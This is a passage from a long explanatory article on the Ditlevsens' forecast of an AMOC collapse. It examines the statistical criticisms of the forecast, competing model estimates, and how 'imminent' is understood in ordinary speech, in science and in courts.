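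If the AMOC didn't reach its threshold in 2025, that wouldn't confirm the forecast, because every rival forecast also made that outcome almost certain. The original curve gave it a 99.3% chance, the corrected curve gave it 99.96%, and anyone who thinks the AMOC will never tip would say 100%. Someone who thought at the start of 2025 that the original and corrected curves were equally likely to be right should, by the end of the year, give the corrected curve a 50.2% chance. If the AMOC still hadn't reached its threshold by 2050, that figure would rise only to about 62%.

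A crossing in 2025 might also not be visible yet, so although it is reasonable to believe that the AMOC did not tip that year, nobody has confirmed it by measurement. The five-year figures above depend on the same belief.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen archived the repaired code before 2025 began. The journal published the correction in 2025, the year that had made the headlines, so readers could wrongly conclude that the researchers had put off the date because nothing had happened.

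## How far can the range be trusted?

The range 2037 to 2109 is too narrow. It covers only the error that random weather could cause if the model, the temperature record and the statistical settings are all correct. When other researchers later changed each of these in turn, the end of the range moved by decades or by thousands of years, and one model that fits the data equally well has no tipping point. These results don't show that the AMOC is safe.

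Much of the criticism comes from Niklas Boers, a climate scientist at the Technical University of Munich, and his colleagues. In July 2023 he told Science Media Centre Spain, which collects experts' reactions for journalists, that the AMOC had lost stability over the past century, but that the uncertainties were far too large to predict the year or even the decade when it would tip. His group has since quantified those uncertainties.

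### A tipping point in the equation

Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a model has the right form. The Ditlevsens' range leaves it out, because all 1,000 simulated histories obey the same equation and that equation always contains a tipping point. Morr and colleagues tried one that can do without it, which they took from *Evaluating model uncertainty in critical threshold estimations from time series data* (2026):

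dX = −(A(X − m)³ + C(X − m) + λ) dt + σ dB

This equation has a cube in place of the square, and a new number, C. If C is negative, the landscape can have two valleys with a ridge between them, and the ball's valley can disappear much as it does in the Ditlevsens' equation. If A and C are both positive, the expression in brackets always increases with X, so it equals zero at exactly one value of X, whatever λ is. The valley then shifts and changes shape but never disappears.

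When Morr and colleagues fitted this equation to the Ditlevsens' fingerprint, they got A = 0.29 and C = 1.68. Both are positive, so the best fit has no tipping point, and the AMOC keeps weakening. Where this valley is shallowest, a disturbance shrinks by two-thirds in about seven months, as it does in the Ditlevsens' model for 2020. After that, the valley in the Ditlevsens' model flattens out by 2065, while this one eventually gets steeper again.

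The cubic model fits the record as well as the original or slightly better. It does better on two standard measures of fit that penalise extra complexity, by 10 points and by 5. Statisticians would usually call the first a clear preference and the second a moderate one. This doesn't prove that the AMOC can't tip, because the cubic model relies on the same fingerprint and the same steady push, and a somewhat different record might have given a negative C. But it does show that we can't tell from 150 years of temperatures whether there is a tipping point ahead.

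Morr and colleagues then generated 1,000 artificial records from the fitted cubic model, in which tipping never happens, and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. About 75% of these records passed the Ditlevsens' test for early-warning signals, the same share as among records made with the Ditlevsens' equation. The method produced dates for them that clustered around the middle of this century, close to the date it gave for the real record. This is probably the most damaging result, because it means the method would likely give a mid-century date for a record like the real one whether or not the ocean can tip.

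The same happens with an even simpler system. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, simulated 10,000 records of a system that has a single stable state and cannot tip. The system's average drifted, and its weather disturbances lasted longer as time went on. The Ditlevsens' method gave a finite tipping date for every record. The method did well on records that followed the Ditlevsens' equation exactly, better than two rival methods. But its dates were too early on records from a simple model of the AMOC that has a tipping point but doesn't follow that equation.

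Slow natural variation is a likely source of false alarms. In the Ditlevsens' model, the effect of a disturbance on the fingerprint fades within months, at least in the early decades. In full climate models, however, the AMOC varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years. A natural swing lasting several decades could therefore look like a slide towards a threshold, and the method cannot account for it.

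The Ditlevsens suggested trying their method on full climate models. Ben-Yami and colleagues report that in a later test on a simulated AMOC collapse, most 150-year stretches, about the length of the real record, did not give an accurate date. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated records in which the AMOC collapsed with 50,000 in which it did not. The usual warning signs overlapped heavily between the two groups, which were statistically indistinguishable until shortly before the tipping.

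### How often the procedure finds the right year

If the Ditlevsens' equation is right, a 95% range should contain the true year in at least 95% of cases, whatever the true year is. Nobody can check this against real collapses. Lohmann points out that people who predict earthquakes or market crashes can test their methods on past events, but human-made climate tipping has no such record. He concludes that the theory would have to be very strong before anyone relied on it.

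Morr and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated oceans instead. They chose a value of A (how strongly the system reacts to a push) and a tipping year, and generated a temperature record from the Ditlevsens' equation. They ran the whole procedure on that record and noted whether the resulting range contained the chosen year. They did this 1,000 times for each of three settings.

With the Ditlevsens' estimates, A = 0.86 and a tipping year of 2065, there was little sign of bias. With A = 0.05 and a tipping year of 3924, the original code never produced a range that contained the right year, because it treats any A below 0.1 as 0.1. After Morr and colleagues removed that limit, 45% of the ranges contained the right year.

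The remaining setting, with A = 0.4 and a tipping year of 2174, is harder to dismiss than the one with a tipping year of 3924, which a defender could call too distant to worry about. About 15% of its ranges were at least as early as the published one, ending in 2109 or sooner. A sound 95% procedure would miss the true year by ending too early in at most 5% of cases. So if the threshold were 148 years away, the procedure would still have about a one in seven chance of producing a range as alarming as the published one. The procedure works when the true year is close to the estimate, but the range is also supposed to cover the true year when it is further away.

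Most of the trouble comes from the penalty on small values of A, which is 0.004 × (1/A − 1) for each month of data when A is below 1. The monthly penalty is small, but it adds up over the roughly 1,150 months between 1924 and 2020. Read as a Bayesian prior, the total penalty makes A = 0.4 more than 400 times less plausible than A = 0.86 before the data are considered. This moves the estimated date earlier twice, once in the fit to the real record and again in the fit to each simulated one.

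The Ditlevsens added the penalty to keep the estimates stable. Without it, some simulated records give tipping times as late as the year 30,000. They used simulations to set its strength, choosing the value whose estimates were closest on average to the known answer. Morr and colleagues repeated that step and also arrived at 0.004. They then examined how other treatments of A affect the range.

| Treatment of small values of A | Central estimate | 95% range |
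|---|---|---|
| Penalty, as published | 2065 | 2037 to 2109 |
| No penalty, original code | not given | 2042 to 2834 |
| No penalty, improved code | not given | 2042 to 5108 |
| Bayesian, with the penalty as the prior | 2065 | 2039 to 2109 |
| Bayesian, all values from 0.1 to 10 equally likely | 2110 | 2050 to 2350 |
| Bayesian, small values mildly discouraged | 2122 | 2055 to 2512 |

The 5108 figure means that the record, without the penalty, hardly limits how late the tipping could be, so the figure shouldn't be read as a forecast. The start of the range moves much less, by at most 18 years.

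### Which temperatures?

The Ditlevsens subtract the global mean temperature twice to get their fingerprint, but their paper also gives results for two alternatives. Subtracting it three times gives an estimate of 2068 and a range of 2037 to 2101, almost the same as before. Subtracting it once, as earlier researchers did, gives an estimate of 2123 and a range of 2075 to 2288.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen comment that the overall trend and conclusions do not change. That holds for the direction of the trend, but hardly for the date. The published 95% range excludes 2123, the alternative central estimate, and the alternative 95% range excludes 2065, the published one. The two ranges differ only in how much global warming is subtracted.

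So the factor of two needs a good justification. To check whether the far north warms twice as fast as the world, Morr and colleagues looked at the Pacific at similar latitudes, where the AMOC should matter much less. They found that the sea surface there had warmed 1.02 times as much as the global mean.

The Ditlevsens chose their factor using direct estimates of the flow from only five ship surveys across the Atlantic between 1957 and 2004. The ships sailed in different months, and the flow changes with the seasons, so researchers must correct for the time of year before they can see any trend. Using their own calculation of the temperatures, Morr and colleagues found that the best factor was 0.29, or 0.92 if they shifted the survey data to resemble the Ditlevsens' graph. They see no compelling reason to change the factor from one to two, though they don't claim that one is ideal. The oceanographer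 Penny Holliday had already objected to this use of the data in July 2023, when she told the Science Media Centre in London that other scientists had long since discredited the claim that the surveys showed a severe decline.

Morr and colleagues also found two mistakes in how the Ditlevsens averaged the temperatures. The Ditlevsens multiplied the temperature of each patch of sea by a weight for its area without dividing by the sum of the weights, and they counted ice-covered patches as water at −1.8°C. Correcting these mistakes barely changes the estimated date, but the rise in variance and autocorrelation is then no longer statistically significant by the Ditlevsens' own test. The Ditlevsens set out to estimate a date only after establishing those signals, so the correction removes the reason for calculating one.

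The quality of the old measurements is another reason for doubt. In the 19th century, ships measured sea surface temperature in few places, so people who compile global records have to fill the gaps. HadISST, the record the Ditlevsens used, fills them in a way that pulls the temperature towards the average where measurements are scarce, which makes the early swings too small. The swings in the record grew as more ships took measurements, and growing variance is the signal the method relies on.

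Ben-Yami and colleagues compared HadISST with three other records, and the variance rose over the whole period only in HadISST. With the Ditlevsens' fingerprint, their method gave tipping times from the 2000s with HadISST to the 3000s with the ERSSTv5 record. Some other fingerprints gave dates beyond 4700. One of these is the dipole, the temperature difference between the North and South Atlantic, which many researchers consider as good as the fingerprint south of Greenland. A third record comes in 200 versions that reflect how inaccurate the old measurements may be, and for some fingerprints nearly a quarter of those versions gave no tipping time. Ben-Yami and colleagues put the overall spread at 2050 to infinity. They made these calculations before the Ditlevsens' correction, but Morr and colleagues repeated them with the corrected code and still got dates thousands of years apart.

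The evidence for the warning signal itself depends on how one measures it. Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints*, found that signs of a slower recovery in the North Atlantic remain significant after allowing for errors and gaps in the data. The 2024 paper uses this result to argue that the AMOC has probably lost stability. It recommends measuring the speed of recovery because gap-filling distorts the variance much more. None of the fingerprints that Morr and colleagues examined shows a significant rise under the Ditlevsens' test, which uses variance and autocorrelation. Ben Yami, Blaschke and colleagues (2026), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, report that climate models show no such signal in simulations of the same historical period. Either the models are too stable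 or the observed signal has some other cause.

### The Ditlevsens' defence

The Ditlevsens mainly argue that they need "as few and sound assumptions as possible". They don't have to know what is pushing the AMOC or rely on climate models, which many researchers suspect make the AMOC too stable. Their two methods gave similar dates, their results hardly changed when they subtracted three times the global mean, and their model passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

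These merits are real, but they do little to support the date. The two methods rely on the same fingerprint and the same straight-line projection. Passing the check of fit is weak evidence, because the artificial records from the cubic model also pass it, even though they never tip. The Ditlevsens justify the straight line by pointing to the nearly steady rise in carbon dioxide's warming effect, but according to Ben-Yami and colleagues, that rise would continue only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and a fast-growing fossil fuel economy.

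The Ditlevsens concede part of this when they write that the uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are involved. Yet in the same paragraph they predict "with high confidence" a tipping that could come as soon as mid-century, and the published range doesn't include the extra uncertainty.

Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen do not seem to have published a reply to Morr and colleagues as of early December 2026. They did help with the work, though, by explaining how they had set the penalty and confirming that Morr and colleagues had correctly understood what the confidence interval meant.

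### Other estimates of the date

If the method can't give a reliable date, other evidence matters more. The most widely quoted is the IPCC's 2021 judgement, made with medium confidence, that there will be no abrupt collapse before 2100. "Medium confidence" describes the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts, so it can't be converted into a percentage. Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026) note in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* that earlier IPCC assessments had high confidence in the same conclusion. None of the climate models behind the 2021 report showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the IPCC warned that they leave out meltwater from Greenland.

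The IPCC and the Ditlevsens contradict each other less than it seems, because the IPCC judged whether the currents will collapse by 2100 and the Ditlevsens estimated when they will cross the threshold. In a climate model, van Westen, Vanderborght and colleagues found that collapse can come decades after the crossing (*Substantial Risk of 21st Century AMOC Tipping even under Moderate Climate Change*, 2024). They ran the model twice with the same moderate emissions but different amounts of fresh water in the North Atlantic. By the 2090s, the AMOC had weakened by 36% in one run and by 31% in the other. The first recovered almost completely over the following centuries. The second, which had weakened less, collapsed after 2150, and van Westen and colleagues conclude that it had tipped some time before 2100.

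They look for the threshold in the surface water between 40 and 60°N. This water can sink as long as it loses buoyancy over the year. Once it starts to gain buoyancy, the AMOC can't sustain itself. From this they estimate a threshold of 3°C of global warming, with a 10% chance that it is below 2.2°C. That would make tipping this century more likely than not in a middle-of-the-road scenario, and at least 90% likely with high emissions.

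The closest competing estimate to the Ditlevsens' range comes from the same institute in Utrecht. In *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse*, Smolders, van Westen and Dijkstra (2024) used a simulated collapse to find where in the Atlantic the warning signs are clearest, which was in the salt content of the water along 34°S, near the southern tip of Africa. They then extrapolated the falling speed of recovery there until it reached zero. In the simulation, where the AMOC tipped in model year 1758, this gave 1787, with a 10 to 90% range of 1688 to 2082. They also applied the method to reanalysis data, which combine real measurements with a model, for 1958 to 2023. This gave a mean estimate of 2050, with a 10 to 90% range of 2037 to 2064, and a 59% probability of collapse before 2050, give or take 17 percentage points.

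Smolders and colleagues warn that their agreement with the Ditlevsens "may just be coincidental". In their simulation, the sea surface south of Greenland, where the Ditlevsens' fingerprint comes from, gave no warning of the collapse. If they are right about where to look, the Ditlevsens used the wrong region. Smolders and colleagues' own date is no more certain. The real record was so short that they had to measure the speed of recovery over 10 years at a time, compared with 70 in the simulation. Two other reanalyses, which are shorter still, put the probability of a collapse before 2050 at 91% and 92%. The range from the simulated test was almost 400 years wide, so it is hard to believe that a much shorter real record could narrow it to 27 years. Smolders and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the tipping time.

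Two other studies from Utrecht suggest that the AMOC is moving towards a collapse, but neither gives a date. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) describes a simulation in which the flow of fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reaches a minimum just before the collapse. Reanalysis data suggest that the real ocean is heading towards that minimum. Smolders and colleagues tried to estimate a tipping year from this flow and found it impossible. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a simulation in which the Gulf Stream drifted north near Cape Hatteras in the United States, then jumped 219 kilometres within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a northward drift since 1993, which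 van Westen and Dijkstra take as indirect evidence that the AMOC is already weakening.

### What climate models show

Other modellers find that the AMOC is much harder to collapse. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (2025), Baker, Bell and colleagues ran 34 climate models with extreme amounts of greenhouse gas or fresh water. The AMOC weakened in all of them but never stopped completely, because strong winds around Antarctica keep drawing deep water to the surface, and that water has to sink again somewhere. Baker and colleagues think the AMOC is unlikely to fall below 6 sverdrups this century.

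One objection to such results is that the models may be too stable, partly because they lack Greenland's meltwater. Mehling and colleagues tested this with a model that reproduces today's AMOC fairly well, including the direction in which it carries fresh water in the South Atlantic. They added a high but physically plausible amount of meltwater to a very high emissions scenario. The meltwater made little difference by 2100, but by the end of the 23rd century the AMOC was down to about 3.5 sverdrups, compared with 7.5 without it. This would be a collapse by many definitions, but the decline followed emissions and was never abrupt. When the modellers returned carbon dioxide to its 2015 level, the AMOC recovered to about 20 sverdrups within 50 years.

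Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, got a similar result in another model with up to 10°C of warming. The AMOC weakened roughly in step with the temperature and recovered promptly when the world cooled. In these two models, the AMOC can almost stop without reaching a tipping point, so there is no tipping time to estimate.

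But the models do not all agree. In the 2026 simulations by van Westen and colleagues, the AMOC collapsed at 2°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose quickly. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has described simulations that run past 2100. In these, winter sinking breaks down in the Labrador, Irminger and Nordic Seas, typically within the next few decades, and the AMOC later shuts down as a result. With high emissions, this happens in every model in that group.

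These disagreements were the subject of the June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. According to MacGilchrist and colleagues, who drew on notes, recordings and a survey of the participants, the experts broadly agreed on several points besides the expected weakening:

- About 20 years of direct measurements are too short to separate a human-made weakening from natural swings.
- The evidence that the AMOC collapsed completely in the distant past is weaker than scientists used to think, although its strength and structure almost certainly changed.
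- Early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of the danger of false alarms.

They disagreed most about whether the AMOC has weakened since about 1850. They also disagreed about whether the cool patch south of Greenland is a reliable fingerprint of the AMOC, since winds, clouds and air pollution affect it too, and about whether the AMOC will tip under realistic warming.

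The Ditlevsens' range depends on both the early-warning signals and the fingerprint. The workshop's conclusions also weaken one argument for their equation, that it matches the curves in an older comparison of climate models where added fresh water caused the collapse. The workshop report describes warming as a distinctly different process, in which a warmer atmosphere stops the ocean from losing heat, and recommends that modellers study tipping with rising carbon dioxide instead.

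### A doubtful range and a real risk

Morr and colleagues say their results do not rule out a collapse or make cutting emissions less important, though they would rather nobody gave the public a date. Removing the penalty or subtracting less global warming makes the estimated date later, but other doubts point to an earlier one. The AMOC could tip before the calculated year if the push on it speeds up, if fast warming can tip it before its current stable state disappears, or if a run of bad weather knocks it out of that state, so 2037 isn't a safe lower limit either.

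As a rough calculation, suppose someone gives the Ditlevsens' corrected estimate only a one in five chance of being about right, and otherwise expects no tipping this century. The illustrative curve for the corrected range gives a 95% chance of reaching the threshold before 2100, so their overall estimate would still be about 19%. For the five years after 2026, it would be about 0.1%.

Few people would accept a 19% chance of losing the AMOC. When the paper came out, Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer at the Potsdam Institute, told Science Media Centre Spain that a single study was limited evidence and that the position of the tipping point was still very uncertain. He took the study seriously anyway because several methods had given similar results and because people would want to rule out this risk almost completely. The agreement between methods looks weaker now than it did in 2023, but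 the wish to rule out the risk doesn't depend on the range.

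## What does "imminent" mean in ordinary speech, in science and in law?

In everyday English, an imminent event is one that is about to happen. The Ditlevsens' forecast doesn't fit that meaning, because it has the AMOC most probably reaching its threshold decades from now. Volcanologists and astronomers use the word on very different time scales, however, and several courts have considered whether a distant environmental harm can be imminent, with some deciding that it can.

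### Nearness, likelihood and certainty

Merriam-Webster defines *imminent* as "happening soon" and notes that people often use the word for something bad that seems "menacingly near". Britannica Dictionary defines it as "happening very soon", and Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) as "threatening to occur immediately". The word comes from a Latin verb meaning to overhang. A boulder that overhangs a road is a threat whether it falls tonight or in fifty years, but the English definitions also require the event to be close.

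Someone who calls an event imminent could be making any of these claims:

- Nearness: if the event happens, it will happen soon.
- Likelihood: the event will probably happen within that short time.
- Certainty: the event is bound to happen, even if it is far off.

In ordinary speech, an event is imminent only if it is both near and likely. Someone with a ticket for tonight's lottery could be rich within hours, but we wouldn't call their wealth imminent, because they will almost certainly lose. A healthy thirty-year-old is certain to die one day, but we don't call their death imminent, because it is probably decades away.

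Speakers who are unsure whether something is imminent usually add a word to show their doubt. One of Merriam-Webster's examples is a news report that a basketball player's first NBA game "could be imminent". If the reporter had written "is imminent", readers would have expected the game within days.

The meaning of "imminent" also depends on the noun it describes. Danger can be imminent without the harm itself being likely. A climber on a crumbling ledge is in imminent danger even if most climbers in that position get down safely. The Ditlevsens wrote of an "imminent collapse", which is a claim about the event. The legal cases below mostly concern an imminent risk or peril, which is easier to establish.

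### Soon compared with what?

How near an event must be to be called imminent depends on how fast things usually happen in that field. In weather forecasting, "imminent" means minutes or hours. One of Merriam-Webster's examples is an automated bulletin from California warning that water collecting on city streets "is occurring or is imminent". American forecasters often issue a tornado warning about ten minutes before the tornado strikes.

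For volcanoes, "imminent" can mean within days. The United States Geological Survey's highest alert level means a hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected. Before the major eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991, volcanologists attached time frames to their alert levels. Level 3 meant an eruption was possible within two weeks, and level 4 meant within 24 hours.

Astronomers work on a far longer timescale. When the red star Betelgeuse dimmed sharply in late 2019, some news reports asked whether its explosion as a supernova was imminent. Most astronomers expected it to explode within the next 100,000 years or so, which is about 1% of its current age of roughly ten million years. The same share of an eighty-year human life is less than ten months.

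An AMOC collapse can be judged on more than one of these scales. In July 2023, the Ditlevsens' best-fitting year for a collapse, 2057, was 34 years away. That is 0.3% of the time since the last ice age ended, about 11,700 years ago, so a scientist who studies ice ages could reasonably call the collapse imminent. Newspaper readers are more likely to compare 34 years, which is longer than most mortgages, with their own lives. Both scales are legitimate, but a writer who uses the long one without saying so will mislead readers who assume the short one.

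### The IPCC's periods and scales

The IPCC avoids much of this trouble by defining its terms by dates. In its 2021 report, the near term is 2021 to 2040, the mid-term is 2041 to 2060 and the long term is 2081 to 2100. Each period lasts 20 years because natural swings make single years a poor guide to the climate. The Ditlevsens' corrected central estimate, 2065, falls between the mid-term and the long term, in the years from 2061 to 2080, which have no label.

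The original range, 2025 to 2095, includes 16 years of the near term. The corrected range, 2037 to 2109, includes only four and extends past the end of the long term. The table uses the illustrative curves from the section on the next few years to show how the probability is spread over the IPCC's periods, so its figures depend on the Ditlevsens' model being right.

| Period | Chance of reaching the threshold, original range | Chance of reaching the threshold, corrected range |
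|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Near term, 2021 to 2040 | 27% | 5% |
| Mid-term, 2041 to 2060 | 44% | 36% |
| No label, 2061 to 2080 | 20% | 38% |
| Long term, 2081 to 2100 | 6% | 16% |
| After 2100 | 2% | 5% |

The IPCC also has a fixed scale for likelihood.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Extremely likely | 95 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
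| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| More likely than not | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0 to 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

On this scale, reaching the threshold in the near term was "unlikely" under the original range and is "very unlikely" under the corrected one. But "unlikely" covers the original probability of 27%, a risk few people would ignore.

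The IPCC rates confidence, which reflects evidence and agreement, on a separate five-level scale from very low to very high. A likelihood term in an IPCC report implies high or very high confidence unless the report states otherwise. In 2021, the IPCC found that the AMOC is "very likely" to weaken this century, but it had only low confidence in how large the decline will be. It had medium confidence that the AMOC will not collapse abruptly before 2100, and gave no likelihood term for that finding.

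Under the IPCC's rules, an author would normally need high confidence in the Ditlevsens' model to translate its 95% into "extremely likely", and the results of Morr and colleagues make high confidence hard to justify. "Imminent" isn't on the IPCC's likelihood or confidence scale, so writers can use the IPCC's vocabulary to describe when an event might come and how probable it is, but not to say whether that makes it imminent.

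### A distant peril that is certain

Judges have less freedom to avoid the word, because it is part of the legal rules they apply. The most direct ruling on distant harm concerns dams on the Danube, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty in 1977 to build. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, fearing harm to the river's wildlife, the groundwater and the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

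International law can excuse a state for breaking a treaty if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". Hungary relied on this rule before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. In its 1997 judgment in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the court held that "imminence" means "immediacy" or "proximity" and goes far beyond possibility. But it added that a long-term peril might also count as imminent once it is shown to be "certain and inevitable", however far off it is.

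On this reasoning, a distant peril could count as imminent if it were certain. The court was cautious, writing only that such a peril "might be held" to be imminent. No peril in the case met the condition. The judges found that the dangers Hungary feared were mostly long-term and, more importantly, uncertain. In June 1989 a committee of Hungary's Academy of Sciences had reported that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were finished. The judges found it difficult to see the danger there as "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent'".

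Budapest's drinking water was a more pressing concern, but the court found that much of the damage to the riverbed had already happened and that Hungary could have put gravel back into the river or, at greater cost, treated the water.

The AMOC forecast has the same weakness as Hungary's case, because the record of direct measurements is still too short. A state that wanted to break a treaty because of the Ditlevsens' range would very probably lose. It would have to show that a collapse is certain, and a court would reject its case because of the uncertainty about the model, without needing to consider the dates.

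### A century-long horizon

A party can sue in U.S. federal court only over an injury that is actual or imminent. In Massachusetts v. EPA, the state and others sued the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007, by five votes to four, that Massachusetts had shown such an injury.

The majority relied heavily on harm that had already begun. Global sea levels had risen by 10 to 20 centimetres in the 20th century and had started to "swallow" the state's coastal land. Repairs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The majority considered the risk of catastrophic harm remote but real.

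Chief Justice John Roberts objected in his dissent that the evidence of future losses was too weak. One of the state's experts predicted that the sea would rise by 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100. Another used a computer model of the coast, with an average error of about 30 centimetres, to map the land that would be lost. Roberts argued that if the court accepted a century-long horizon and a chain of estimates, the requirement of imminence would become "utterly toothless".

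His objection is stronger for the AMOC than for the Massachusetts coast. The Ditlevsens' range also depends on a series of estimates, and changing one of them can move the date by decades. The majority's main argument is also harder to apply to the AMOC, because nobody disputed the rise in sea level, whereas experts still disagree about whether the AMOC has weakened since about 1850.

### Real and immediate risk

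The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) took a much broader view in a case that Urgenda, an environmental foundation, brought against the state. Urgenda wanted the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect people from a "real and immediate risk" to their lives. The government argued that the danger of climate change was too general to count as such a risk.

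The judges disagreed, holding that "immediate" means the risk directly threatens the people involved, not that the harm must come soon. A danger that would arise only a few decades later could therefore qualify, and the state had to act if there was a "sufficiently genuine possibility" of it. The judges upheld the order to cut emissions by 25%.

Under this reading, a danger can be imminent without being near or likely. The AMOC range would qualify fairly easily, even for someone who gives the Ditlevsens' estimate only a one in five chance of being about right. The judges included climate tipping points among the dangers, and noted that the risk of reaching one rises more and more steeply between 1 and 2°C of warming. But they were interpreting a duty to protect people, and a reader who sees "imminent" in a headline has no reason to expect a meaning that leaves out time.

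The European Court of Human Rights, which has the final say on the Convention, considered the same question in 2024. An association of more than 2,000 Swiss women, with an average age of 73, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court said that imminence involves closeness in both space and time, but it relaxed the requirement for climate cases because the harm may be inevitable and irreversible. *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland*, a commentary from the Cambridge International Law Journal, quotes the new wording, which requires a threat to be serious, genuine and "sufficiently ascertainable", with "an element of material and temporal proximity".

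So the European court kept part of the requirement that the harm be near, which the Dutch judges had dropped. It didn't apply the new wording to the facts, because it decided the association's case on the right to private and family life and left open whether the right to life applied. It isn't clear how much time an "element" of proximity allows. In this case the harm was already occurring, since heatwaves were killing older people in Switzerland. A threshold that the AMOC may cross in the 2060s would be a harder case. The requirement that the threat be "sufficiently ascertainable" might be a greater obstacle than proximity, because the estimated year depends so much on statistical choices.

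### Ten to fifteen years

The shortest of the disputed time spans, 10 to 15 years, comes from a case about Kiribati, a Pacific island state. Ioane Teitiota sought asylum in New Zealand because rising seas were contaminating the fresh water and eroding the land at home. New Zealand rejected his claim and deported him in 2015. He complained to the United Nations committee that oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights, arguing that Kiribati would be uninhabitable in that time.

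In its *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that sea-level rise is likely to make Kiribati uninhabitable but still rejected Teitiota's claim. The majority reasoned that 10 to 15 years could leave enough time for Kiribati, with help from other countries, to protect its people or move them. They also noted that New Zealand's authorities had examined this thoroughly, and that they would overturn such an assessment only if it was clearly arbitrary or mistaken. Two members dissented.

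*Analysis of imminence in international protection claims* argues that many lawyers misread the decision as saying that a deported person must face imminent harm. Under the committee's rules, imminence helps to decide whether it will hear a complaint. The person must then show a real risk of irreparable harm, but that harm does not have to be imminent. The 10 to 15 years mattered because other people could act in the meantime to reduce the risk. The article recommends dropping the word "imminence" from such cases and asking whether the harm is reasonably foreseeable.

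The committee's summary of the case says that the New Zealand tribunal that first heard Teitiota's appeal took an "imminent" risk to mean one that is at least likely to occur. But the tribunal rejected that reading in its decision, which the article quotes. It held that the risk had to be more than speculation but could be less likely than not. Even a committee of human rights lawyers misreported the meaning of the word, so newspaper readers are unlikely to agree on it.

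The International Court of Justice returned to the subject in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. UNSW's *How the ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change addresses displacement* (2025) sets out the passage on deportation, in which the court follows the committee. States must not send people back if there are substantial grounds for believing they face a "real risk of irreparable harm" to the right to life. The passage sets no time limit and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. Elsewhere the court calls the consequences of climate change an "urgent and existential threat", but a threat can be urgent without being imminent.

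These rulings differ partly because the judges were deciding different things. In the Danube case, a finding of imminence would have excused a broken treaty, so the court required near certainty. In Urgenda, the finding obliged a government to protect its own population, and a genuine possibility of harm was enough. A legal definition of "imminent" can't be applied directly to a scientific paper, because nobody has settled what follows from using the word there.

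### The range under each test

The table applies the three tests to the Ditlevsens' forecast for readers of the original paper in July 2023 and of the corrected one in December 2026. The probabilities again come from the illustrative curves.

| Test | Original range, July 2023 | Corrected range, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Range begins in 2 years; best-fitting year is 34 years away | Range begins in just over 10 years; best-fitting year is 39 years away |
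| Likelihood within 10 years | 11% | 2% |
| Year by which the crossing becomes "likely" (66%) | About 2057, 34 years away | About 2073, 46 years away |
| Certainty | Assumed in the model | Assumed in the model |

Whether a range of years is near depends on which year one picks. In 2023, almost anyone would have considered the first year of the range close, but the central estimate was close only on the long timescale of ice ages and ocean circulation. Since the correction, even the first year is more than a decade away, so the easier argument for calling the collapse imminent no longer holds.

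The forecast fails the likelihood test for anyone who takes "soon" to mean about ten years. In 2023 it passed only for someone willing to call 34 years soon, and that person would now have to accept 46 years. These are dates for crossing the threshold, so the wait is longer for anyone who took "imminent collapse" to mean that the currents would stop.

The word "imminent" fits the forecast better when it describes the danger of a collapse rather than the collapse itself. In 2023, someone who trusted the model could have written that the AMOC was in imminent danger of tipping, because an 11% risk in ten years is serious for an event of this size. That claim is harder to defend with a risk of 2%, although people who buy fire insurance accept that smaller risks can be worth worrying about.

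The forecast does not show that the collapse is inevitable, as it would have to be to count as imminent in the sense that the International Court of Justice allowed. The range of years can be read as leaving only the date in doubt, but the tipping point itself is an assumption of the model. Even if that assumption is correct, the collapse is not inevitable while people can still cut emissions.

This could change once the AMOC crosses its threshold. If nothing could then stop the decline, the collapse would be certain but still far off, which is the situation the court described in 1997. In that sense, the range 2037 to 2109 is an estimate of when a collapse would become imminent.

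## Can a collapse be urgent without being imminent?

A collapse that is decades away is already urgent if preventing it would take most of the time left. Cutting global emissions to net zero would take about 30 years at best, so to keep the AMOC from crossing its threshold in 2065, the world would have to start by about 2035. It is hard to know which date to use, because people use "collapse" for events that may be a century apart.

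### Five dates

A chair that tips over passes its balance point, gets beyond anyone's reach and hits the floor within about a second. In an ocean, the corresponding dates can be much further apart:

- Threshold: the AMOC crosses its tipping point. The Ditlevsens' range is for this date.
- Commitment: the collapse becomes unavoidable, whatever people do about emissions.
- Completion: the deep currents have stopped.
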